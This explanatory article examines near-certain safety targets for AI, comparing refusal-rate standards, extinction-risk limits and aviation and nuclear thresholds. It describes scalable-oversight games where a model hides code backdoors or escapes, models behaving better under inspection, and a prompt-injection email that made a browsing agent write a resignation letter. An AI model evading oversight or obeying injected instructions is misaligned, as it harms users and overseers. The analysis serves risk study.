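# Near-certain safety targets for AI and how they change what labs and regulators do

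## What a near-certain safety target is

A near-certain safety target is a requirement that an AI system never or almost never fail. Regulators, researchers and companies have expressed such targets as percentages, probabilities and promises. China's national standard for generative AI services, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires a service to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by PC Gamer, says the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable is closer to 1 in 100 million per year. Anthropic, which develops Claude, promised in the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) not to proceed with more capable models until it had matching safeguards.

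The Chinese figure is the loosest of these. A service can get 15 of the 300 sampled questions wrong and still pass. Even if a regulator raised the threshold to 99.9%, the rule would still be a different kind of requirement from Russell's or Anthropic's.

### Four kinds of target

The Chinese rule sets a pass rate on a test. Testers compile a bank of questions, put a sample of them to the model and calculate the refusal rate, which is the share of the sample that the model declines to answer. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so the Standardization Administration of China also caps false refusals at 5% of a second sample, made up of questions the model should answer.

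A pass rate describes only the questions tested, as the testers worded them. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that a static benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score shows that the model makes few errors on that distribution, but not how it will perform when the distribution shifts. Users constantly shift it by writing in other languages, burying requests in long documents, or using jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make the model break its safety rules. Researchers who test jailbreaks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the model to do what it should refuse.

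What happens outside the test is a second quantity, the failure rate in real use: of all the harmful requests that people actually send, the share that get a harmful answer. Suppose that this rate is very good, so that the model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests in daily service and not only in the laboratory. Suppose also that the service receives a million such requests a day, a round number chosen for the arithmetic. Then

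1,000,000 × (1 − 0.999) = 1,000 harmful answers a day,

or 365,000 a year. To get down to one a day, the model would have to refuse 99.9999%.

Repetition also helps a single attacker. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of working, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent (a jailbreak that worked once will often work again, and some requests may never work), so 63% is only a rough guide. Still, an attack success rate means little unless the tester also reports how many tries the attacker had.

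The damage from a thousand harmful answers a day depends on what they contain. A 99.9% target is probably stricter than anyone needs if they are insulting poems, but nowhere near strict enough if they are usable instructions for making a pathogen. Calculating a probability of harm per year, the kind of number Russell gives, therefore also requires the chance q that a single harmful answer leads to the harm in question. When the probabilities are small, the yearly chance is roughly the number of harmful answers multiplied by q. With 365,000 harmful answers a year and a yearly limit of 1 in 100 million, q would have to stay below about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 36 trillion, which is too small for anyone to measure directly. The calculation also leaves out every catastrophe that doesn't involve an answer to a user, such as one caused by a model that evades its developers' control.

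A near-certain safety target is a kind of risk threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, stated as a likelihood together with a severity of harm. Its examples come from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Because the aviation limit applies per flight-hour, the number of failures it allows grows with the hours flown. At the limit, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have one such failure a century on average, and a fleet ten times the size would have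 one a decade.

Anthropic's 2023 promise contains no number. It belongs to a fourth kind of target, the promise in words, which in its pure form is unconditional. Anthropic's came close to that but made one exception. The policy said that the company could envisage loosening its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. Sixteen companies made a looser commitment at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Koessler and colleagues recount that the companies agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". How firm both commitments are depends a great deal on who decides what "adequately" means, and on what evidence.

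In practice, AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. According to the brief, companies prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds because abilities are easier to test than risks. Aviation regulators had accident data and understood how aircraft fail, but AI developers have little historical data and may meet new kinds of failure. However, an ability is only a proxy for risk. How much harm it does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared.

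Risk thresholds and capability thresholds are both acceptance criteria, the rules by which a regulator or company decides that the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. An acceptance criterion need not be a fixed threshold. Under the British rule known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", an operator must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Some AI developers use marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that they do not all use the same baseline. Two companies could both keep the same promise of "adequate" safeguards while accepting quite different amounts of risk.

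### Goodhart's law

A number tends to become a less reliable measure once someone has to reach it. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it". In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording, quoted in FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

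English ambulance services are a well-documented case. From 2001 the government expected every ambulance trust (a local organization within the National Health Service) to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening within 8 minutes. A year later it made the target part of a public rating. The press reported trusts that missed it badly as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that 3 of 32 trusts met the target in 2000–2001 and 26 of 31 in 2004–2005.

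Some of that improvement was fictitious. In some trusts, inspectors found a spike in response times at exactly 8 minutes and a shortage of calls just after it, where they had expected a ragged decline with no jump at any minute. Staff in around a third of trusts had "corrected" the times. Other staff described a culture in which arriving in 8.01 minutes and saving the patient counted as a failure. The trusts also barely improved at reaching less urgent calls within 8 minutes, for which there was no target.

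People who cite Goodhart's law often leave out that ambulances did arrive sooner under the target. The inspectors estimated that the worst of the corrections added at most 6% to a trust's reported performance, while performance had risen by up to 20% since 1999. In Wales, which adopted the same target without the public rating, fewer than 60% of the urgent calls got a response in time, and the Welsh government reacted by lowering the target. So a target can work even if Goodhart's law holds. The law implies only that the reported number differs to some degree from what people care about, and that someone has to check by how much.

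The test score is the equivalent of the stopwatch for an AI model. A developer can raise a refusal rate by making the model better at recognizing dangerous requests, but also by training it on questions that resemble the test or making it refuse anything that contains an alarming word. The score alone does not show which of these happened, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, warns that high scores are "not self-interpreting". The survey borrows a classification of Goodhart effects from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and two of their categories are especially relevant to near-certain targets. In the adversarial kind, people manipulate the measure, as the ambulance staff did. In the extremal kind, a measure that tracks its goal well over the ordinary range stops tracking it at the extreme values that a near-certain target requires.

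Risk thresholds can also be gamed. Koessler and colleagues list the incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates as one of the drawbacks of such thresholds. An estimate of AI risk may be even easier to manipulate than a stopwatch reading, since it rests on many judgments that an outsider cannot check.

### Why people ask for zero

Zero is appealing partly for practical reasons. A rule that allows no failures is easy to state, and a single failure shows that someone broke it. It is also easy to defend in public, whereas an official who proposes to allow five deaths a year has to explain why the number isn't four. Koessler and colleagues also argue for setting risk thresholds in advance, because a company that has already built a model has strong reasons to decide in hindsight that its risk is acceptable. That argument supports a firm threshold, but the threshold could just as well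 be above zero.

People are also drawn to zero risk itself. Economists use the term "certainty premium" for the extra amount people will pay to remove a risk completely, compared with an equal reduction that leaves some of it. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, measured this premium in more than 1,500 people at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. Interviewers showed each person a new insecticide or toilet bowl cleaner, invented for the study. They said the current product, at $10 a bottle for the insecticide and $2 for the cleaner, caused 15 injuries of each of two types for every 10,000 bottles. Then they asked how much more the person would pay for a version that caused fewer injuries.

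Standard economic theory predicts that each further cut in risk is worth a little less than the one before, because the buyer by then has less money and faces less risk. The table gives the average value people put on each successive cut of five injuries of each type per 10,000 bottles.

| Product and household | From 15 to 10 | From 10 to 5 | From 5 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecticide, no young children | $1.04 | $0.34 | $2.41 |
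| Insecticide, young children | $1.84 | $0.54 | $5.71 |
| Toilet cleaner, no young children | $0.65 | $0.19 | $0.83 |
| Toilet cleaner, young children | $0.99 | $0.24 | $0.99 |

The values in the middle column fit the theory, but those in the last column do not. Insecticide buyers without young children valued the last cut seven times as much as the middle one, although both prevented exactly the same number of injuries. In that group, 65% valued the last cut more than the middle one and only 6% did the reverse, so the result did not come from a few big spenders.

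It is less clear why this happens. People may be paying for relief from worry, which would be quite rational. But then they should pay something extra to eliminate both injury risks at once, and Viscusi and colleagues found no clear sign that they do. They lean towards the explanation that people overestimate small probabilities. If people overestimate a risk of 5 in 10,000 but not a risk of zero, the final reduction seems larger than the earlier ones. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had included a similar idea in their 1979 theory of how people choose between gambles.

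The prices were hypothetical, so the dollar figures are not reliable estimates of what shoppers would really spend. The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The questionnaire numbers complete removal before the partial cuts, which could have made the partial cuts look worse by comparison.

In the same interviews, 77% of the insecticide buyers without young children said they would not buy a version with 16 injuries of each type instead of 15, at any discount. The public may well react the same way when a regulator announces a permitted failure rate for a new kind of machine, because from their point of view it is an increase from zero.

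Policymakers share the preference, at least partly. For *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste* (1993), Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther sent a questionnaire to American legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and experts on waste policy. One question described two cities where leaking landfills would together cause 12 cases of cancer a year. In one version, two of the available plans each prevented six cases, and a third cleaned up the smaller city's landfill completely but prevented only five. The third plan was plainly the worst, yet 42% of respondents did not rank it last, and 11% ranked it best. Legislators, judges and environmentalists made this choice most often, and economists and waste experts made it least often. Fewer than one in ten legislators returned the form, so the percentages are weak evidence about legislatures as a whole.

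For these reasons, a near-certain target will be popular whether or not it prevents the most harm. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence in its favor, though the target may still be right.

### Three views

People hold three broad views about what to ask of AI developers. Some demand near-certainty because, they argue, nobody could learn from a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples civilization. Others want a regulator or company to set a limit by weighing the risk against the technology's benefits and the cost of making it safer, and to accept that the limit will be above zero. A third group would replace near-certain targets with goals that developers can reach and outsiders can check, along with honest reports of the remaining risk. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether any amount of testing can show a failure rate as low as the target, whether a strict pass mark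 improves the model or mainly its score, and whether people who must report almost no failures will prevent failures or hide them. The rest is about values, above all how much benefit it is right to give up to avoid a small chance of an enormous loss, and who has the right to decide.

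## The case for demanding near-certainty

There are two independent arguments for demanding near-certainty. Stuart Russell and others argue that even a small chance of human extinction is too much, because nobody could recover from it. Security engineers argue that a defense that stops 99% of attacks will fail against someone who can keep trying, even if the target is only an email account.

### From meltdown to extinction

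Russell bases his limit for extinction risk on the nuclear risk that people already accept. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes him as saying that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Russell concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

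Russell doesn't derive that multiplier, but one in 100 million times 100,000 is one in 1,000, as is one in a billion times a million. He therefore seems to put the present risk at around 0.1% a year, which is fairly low compared with estimates from people in the industry. Whitworth lists 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, though these figures have no time period attached and Amodei's is for catastrophic harm in general. Spread over a century, 10% comes to about 0.1% a year. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk at more than 10% within a decade, or at least 1% a year.

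The table shows what such risks would mean if they stayed constant, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Average deaths per year | Years until extinction is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (Russell's stricter limit) | 8 | 690 million |
| 1 in 100 million (his looser limit) | 80 | 69 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (implied by his multiplier) | 8 million | 690 |
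| 1 in 100 (Hubinger's minimum) | 80 million | 69 |

Russell's limit is less extreme than it sounds for a technology this widespread, since it works out to an average of 80 deaths a year.

The reactor figure he starts from is shaky. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives it as one in a million, but *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American limit of one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core. His conclusion holds with either figure. If he started from one in 10,000 and made the same jump, the tolerable risk of extinction would be one in 100,000 to one in a million per year, and a present risk of one in 1,000 would still be 100 to 1,000 times too high. Whether the present risk is anywhere near one in 1,000 matters much more, and the industry's numbers are guesses.

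Averages also leave out the fact that extinction, unlike other accidents, allows no second attempt. Russell compares living with AI more powerful than people to the whole world boarding a plane that takes off, never lands and "has to work perfectly for ever, having never been tried or tested before". Aircraft makers learned from crashes and later passengers benefited, but nobody would be left to benefit from the lessons of an extinction.

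### How much follows from the stakes

A huge potential death toll does not by itself justify a risk limit near zero. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that releasing a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average. Gowers (2026) notes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that, by the same arithmetic, research that cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives. Yet Häggström declines to condemn a release on this calculation alone. Decision theorists still argue about whether multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss is valid, a dispute that goes back to Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

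The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes the stakes seriously but accepts far more risk than Russell. According to Häggström, Aaronson would not halt AI development over a total extinction probability below 2%, because humanity faces many other threats and AI might save it from them. Even spread over a century, 2% is about one in 5,000 a year, some 20,000 times Russell's looser limit.

Häggström warns against applying a figure like Aaronson's to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Russell's limit avoids this problem if it covers all AI systems together, because the total permitted risk then stays the same however many models companies release.

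The lack of consent also supports Russell's position. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Someone who gambles with other people's lives should arguably be held to a much lower limit on risk than someone who gambles only with their own. Häggström wants voters who understand the risk to decide democratically. He doesn't think every individual should have a veto, since that would stop any project that affects many people.

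Some people reject the premise. Franzen is more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill each other, and Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* argues that wiping out the species would not be easy. If they are right, AI may already meet Russell's limit, but it is very hard to be confident enough to say so. If a skeptic is 99.9% sure that AI cannot cause extinction, and the risk would be 1% a year if the skeptic is wrong, the overall risk is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 a year. That is still 1,000 times the looser limit. Even 99.9% confidence is hard to justify, because arguments about a new technology probably contain a fatal mistake more often than one time in 1,000.

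Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof, and Russell puts it on developers. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview in German, he says that companies must prove their systems are safe and benefit people, though he concedes that "safe" is hard to define for AI. In testimony quoted by PC Gamer, he says the risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards. He adds that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He therefore can't defend his multiplier as a measurement, only the claim that nothing the executives and experts have said gives anyone a reason to believe the risk is close to one in 100 million.

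### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI, which he and his students call the Compton constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he says in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*.

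The name comes from the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story that Engels and colleagues call apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test, in 1945, after estimating that the chance of the explosion igniting the atmosphere was below 3 in 100,000. PC Gamer gives the estimate as one in three million, about 90 times lower. With either figure, the precedent is less reassuring than it sounds, because the physicists' written report still called further work on the question "highly desirable", as Häggström points out.

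PC Gamer gives Tegmark's own figure for AI as 90%. The research behind it, by Engels and colleagues, is a study of scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. The team turned oversight into four games between language models. In each, a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to get around it:

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
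- In Debate, a judge (the Guard) has to pick the right answer after two models have argued for opposite sides.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, a model playing the AI of a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months while another tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides who won.

From the results the team gave each model an Elo rating for each role, as chess federations do for players. Elo ratings translate into chances of winning:

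P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini in a game therefore wins one time in 11. The team also took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability. They used those lines to estimate what happens when the Houdini is generally much more capable than the Guard.

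People could use a model they trust to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next, and so on, rather than pitting a weak Guard directly against a strong Houdini. Every link has to hold, so the chain's success probability is the product of the links' probabilities, and the best chain has the number of steps that maximizes this product. For a Houdini 400 general points above the first Guard, the best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Tegmark's 90% matches the failure rates in Backdoor Code and Wargames. The Debate result is close to the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

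These failure rates come from games and shouldn't be read as the chance of losing control of a real system. The researchers instructed the Houdinis to misbehave, so the results don't measure how likely an AI is to try. Role-playing an escape is also quite different from escaping. Other simplifications may make the results too optimistic. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans, and the 400-point gap is illustrative. Oversight would succeed even less often against a stronger system. The calculation also assumes that the fitted lines continue and that the links in the chain fail independently. Engels and colleagues say the success rate can serve as an estimate of the real risk only once researchers have measured it in more realistic settings, and nobody has calculated the Compton constant yet.

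The paper is more useful for showing why a modest failure rate may not be good enough. Suppose people have to repeat the oversight process at regular intervals, and a single failure means losing control permanently. If each round fails with probability p, the number of rounds until control is as likely lost as kept is

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p).

If each round carries a probability p of losing control, the chance of still having control falls to half after between six and seven rounds at p = 10%, and after 69 rounds at p = 1%. Multiplying the number of rounds by the time between them gives what the paper calls the control half-life. A government could lengthen it by demanding a smaller p or by making the dangerous step less frequent, but a limit on p alone would not restrict how often the step is taken.

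### What the companies' frameworks leave out

Tegmark demands a number, and most companies' safety frameworks do not give one. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none of the five companies stated how much remaining risk it considered acceptable or laid out a way to estimate it. They published the review through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, but do not speak for the institute.

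Collman and colleagues mainly object that companies list the dangers they can foresee, describe safeguards for those, and then proceed as if the list were complete. Companies also need some idea of how many dangers their lists miss. For example, Anthropic's policy said that the company did not understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments, but also promised a compelling case that no danger left out of its tests posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues argue that these statements are inconsistent. A company could reasonably leave persuasion out after showing that the risk was low, but not because it didn't understand the risk.

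Collman and colleagues also argue that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a user with more time or a better method may get it to do something dangerous when testers could not. Frameworks that trigger stronger safeguards at a certain test result treat that result as an upper bound. To show how much more confident this makes the frameworks sound, they insert the missing words into the companies' own sentences. For example, Google DeepMind's safeguards for models that "pose risks of severe harm" become safeguards for models that "we assess to" pose such risks.

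As a remedy, Collman and colleagues propose that companies publish numbers, even if the numbers are guesses, and update them. Critics would attack any number a company gave, but Collman and colleagues say this is largely the point, because outsiders can't examine a judgment that a company keeps to itself.

They propose halting any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits. This rule doesn't require near-certainty and is much looser than a limit of one in 100 million, but it leads to a similar conclusion because they expect an honest risk estimate to be unacceptably high, whatever the benefits. Anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the documents. Their explanation, that companies avoid numbers because honest ones would discourage investors and alarm policymakers, is plausible but unproven. The review covers only versions from December 2023 to March 2025, and at least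 OpenAI has since revised its framework.

Collman and colleagues mention that AI also differs from older industries in that the system under assessment may be able to subvert the assessment. Unlike a bridge, a model might behave better when it is being inspected. If this is possible, the developer faces an adversary as well as a hazard, and a good average result is no longer very reassuring.

### Attackers who keep trying

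The everyday version of this problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while working for someone else. OpenAI built an automated attacker to test its Atlas browsing agent, and VentureBeat describes one of the attacks it found. The attacker planted an email containing hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the agent scanned the inbox to write an out-of-office reply, it followed those instructions and wrote a resignation letter to the user's CEO.

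Willison (2025), a software developer, complains that whenever he discusses prompt injection, someone argues that a defense that works 99% of the time is still worthwhile because no security fix is 100% effective. He replies that some fixes are, citing the standard protection against SQL injection, an older attack.

Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site looks up users by pasting whatever a visitor types into a command:

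`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '[visitor's text]'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early. The database treats the rest as part of the command, and because 1 always equals 1, it returns every user's record. With a parameterized query, the site sends the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the visitor's text separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before it handles the text, so it can use the text only as a name. If the visitor types the same thing, the database searches for a person called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody.

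Programmers sometimes forget the placeholder, but Willison says that once someone reports the mistake, he can fix it and restore 100% protection. Developers of language models have no comparable fix. The model receives the user's instructions and the attacker's email as one stream of text, and training makes it more likely, but not certain, to follow the user's instructions. Training the model to resist one malicious email may leave it open to a reworded version.

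The 99% figure is misleading because it is an average over the attacks that a tester happened to try. If a model resists 990 of 1,000 known injections, an attacker will look for one of the ten that work, and can then reuse it against everyone who runs the same model. Even an attacker who guessed at random, with a 1% chance per try, would more likely than not succeed within 69 tries. Collman and colleagues make the stronger claim that against a system optimized to exploit gaps, covering 99% of the threat surface "can translate into a 1% rate of successful defense".

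Willison is right that it is reasonable to want a complete fix, and that nobody should give an agent control of the company bank account because it scored 99%. But he hasn't shown that 99% is worthless. It stops careless attackers and makes determined ones work harder, which may be enough when little is at stake. His 100% also covers less than it seems to. Parameterized queries block one kind of attack by design, which is closer to a proof than to a perfect test score, and they don't stop someone who has stolen a password.

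In a post that VentureBeat quotes, OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also warned that developers may never be able to prevent it fully. On this view, designers should assume that some attacks will succeed and plan to limit the damage. OpenAI advises people to keep its agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, to check carefully before approving an email or a purchase, and to avoid broad instructions, such as telling it to review their emails and take whatever action is needed.

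A designer who gives up on near-certainty for the model can get some of it back by restricting the system around it. For example, an agent without access to the email account cannot send a resignation letter, whatever it has read. These restrictions make the agent less useful, and they do little when the model's answer is itself the harm. If somebody talks a model into explaining how to make a pathogen, limiting its access to accounts does not help. It is also far from clear that anyone could contain a system much more capable than its designers, which is the case Russell worries about.

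### A limit that works as a ban

A limit that nobody can meet is in practice a ban on whatever it covers, and companies use this to object to having any limit. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarizes a January 2026 webinar in which Russell says companies argue that they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so governments are not allowed to have one. He says that argument "wouldn't go down too well" for nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or airplanes.

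Russell asks his audience to imagine an aviation industry that breeds enormous birds to carry passengers. When the regulator asks for evidence of safety, the companies answer that they can't guarantee anything because they don't know how the birds work, and that the birds keep eating people or dropping them in the ocean. Most people would tell the industry to find another way to fly rather than ask the regulator to lower its standards. Russell accepts the equivalent conclusion for AI, that training a giant black box may not be a feasible way to build systems with the guarantees people need.

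He is prepared to ban the present method, at least for the most dangerous systems, but not all AI. According to Stellar Moments, he would tolerate different failure rates for different harms, and suggests that a system impersonating a human once a month might be acceptable. He tells Handelsblatt that the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities, should wait until researchers know how to make it safe in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. He thinks a safe route exists, though he calls it "a long, narrow, difficult technology path" in his interview with Whitworth. In October 2025, he was among some 800 people who signed a letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until developers could build it safely.

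Even Russell's preferred route, building provably safe AI, may not meet his risk limit of one in 100 million. Developers would still have to argue that the proof covers everything that matters, and that argument could be wrong. The limit leaves almost no room for such mistakes. Read literally, it might exclude any AI that could conceivably cause extinction, including one that Russell would be happy to see built.

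Others would openly accept a limit that amounts to a ban, because a ban is what they want. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, because other measures may reduce the risk "but not to an acceptable level". A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes preventing superintelligence by controlling or eliminating the advanced chips that AI development depends on. Whitworth notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI see no way to make an AI both superintelligent and safe.

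They direct the demand at governments because a company that stopped alone would probably just lose its place to competitors. Russell says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does (Gardels, *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*). He calls it a total dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

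The objection does count against anyone who presents a risk limit of one in 100 million as a technical standard that a diligent company could meet next year. Legislators who set such a low limit may impose a ban without realizing it. They may then fail to decide how long it lasts, who enforces it and what people lose in the meantime, which they would know to do if they voted for a ban explicitly.

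## The case for setting a limit by weighing risk and cost

Airlines, nuclear plants and chemical works all operate under risk limits above zero. Many people want governments to set such limits for AI companies too, after openly weighing risk, benefit and cost. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. They found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk, and companies must then show they meet it. AI companies, by contrast, mostly governed themselves.

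The older limits are more complicated than the single numbers people quote in debates about AI. Regulators also weighed risk against cost less than one might expect when they set them.

### One in a billion flight hours

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliner manufacturers, bases the permitted probability of a failure on how much harm the failure would do.

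| Severity | Typical effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter, and failures that don't affect safety, such as a broken entertainment screen, have no limit. A single refusal rate for a mixed bank of questions doesn't account for how severe each failure would be.

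The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators started from the rate of severe accidents at the time, which they put at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that failures of the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of these. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share:

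(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 / 1,000,000,000.

The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure separately, not to the whole aircraft. If there were 100 kinds, all at the limit, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would average one catastrophe a year, rather than the one a century it would average if the limit covered the whole aircraft. The FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals, but AI researchers sometimes read them that way. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one per billion flight hours as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and converts it into one per 114,155 plane-years.

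The regulators combined the accident rate at the time with two round guesses, without weighing lives against the benefits of flying. The FAA has kept the result because experience in service has shown that the safety achieved is acceptable.

The FAA also doesn't rely on the one-in-a-billion figure alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and calculating a probability below one in a billion isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also drops the probability requirement where nobody can estimate one. It exempts emergency lighting, for example, because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds, and requires particular design features instead. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, including software, manufacturers can rely on checks of the development process, which become more rigorous as the possible consequences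 get worse. A regulator who copied only the one-in-a-billion figure for AI would leave out the parts of the FAA's system that fit AI best.

### Core damage, releases and deaths

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its safety goals on the risks people already face. According to NRC staff, an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no higher than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people in the wider area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Roughly one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, so the first goal works out to about one in 2 million per year.

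The figure of one in 10,000 per reactor-year is for damage to the reactor's core, which need not kill anyone. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain that nuclear engineers estimate risk in three stages: how often the core is damaged, how likely the containment is to fail and release radioactive material, and how the release would affect people and the environment. A plant expected to suffer core damage once in 10,000 years can still meet a goal of one death in 2 million person-years if the chance that the damage leads to a given neighbor's death is at most 1 in 200.

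Both versions of Russell's meltdown figure, one in ten million and one in a million per year, are much stricter than the American figure for core damage. Someone may have used "meltdown" to mean a large radioactive release, for which Behrens and Özcan give the American limit as one in a million per reactor-year. That could explain the second version, but the one-in-ten-million version matches neither American figure. Anyone reasoning from reactors to extinction should probably start from the limits on deaths or releases anyway, since a ruined core inside an intact containment is mostly a financial disaster.

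The NRC's safety goals help the regulator decide what to require, but they are not a limit that each plant must meet. NRC staff say that the policy statement containing the goals "was not a regulation". It mainly influenced the guidelines the NRC uses when it considers making existing plants add safety measures. Behrens and Özcan also give the core damage figure a different legal status when they write that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate that they are below it.

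### Britain's three bands

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), weighs risk against cost much more explicitly. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides the yearly risk of death to an individual into three bands:

- Above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances.
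- Below one in a million, it is broadly acceptable.
- In between, it is tolerable if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

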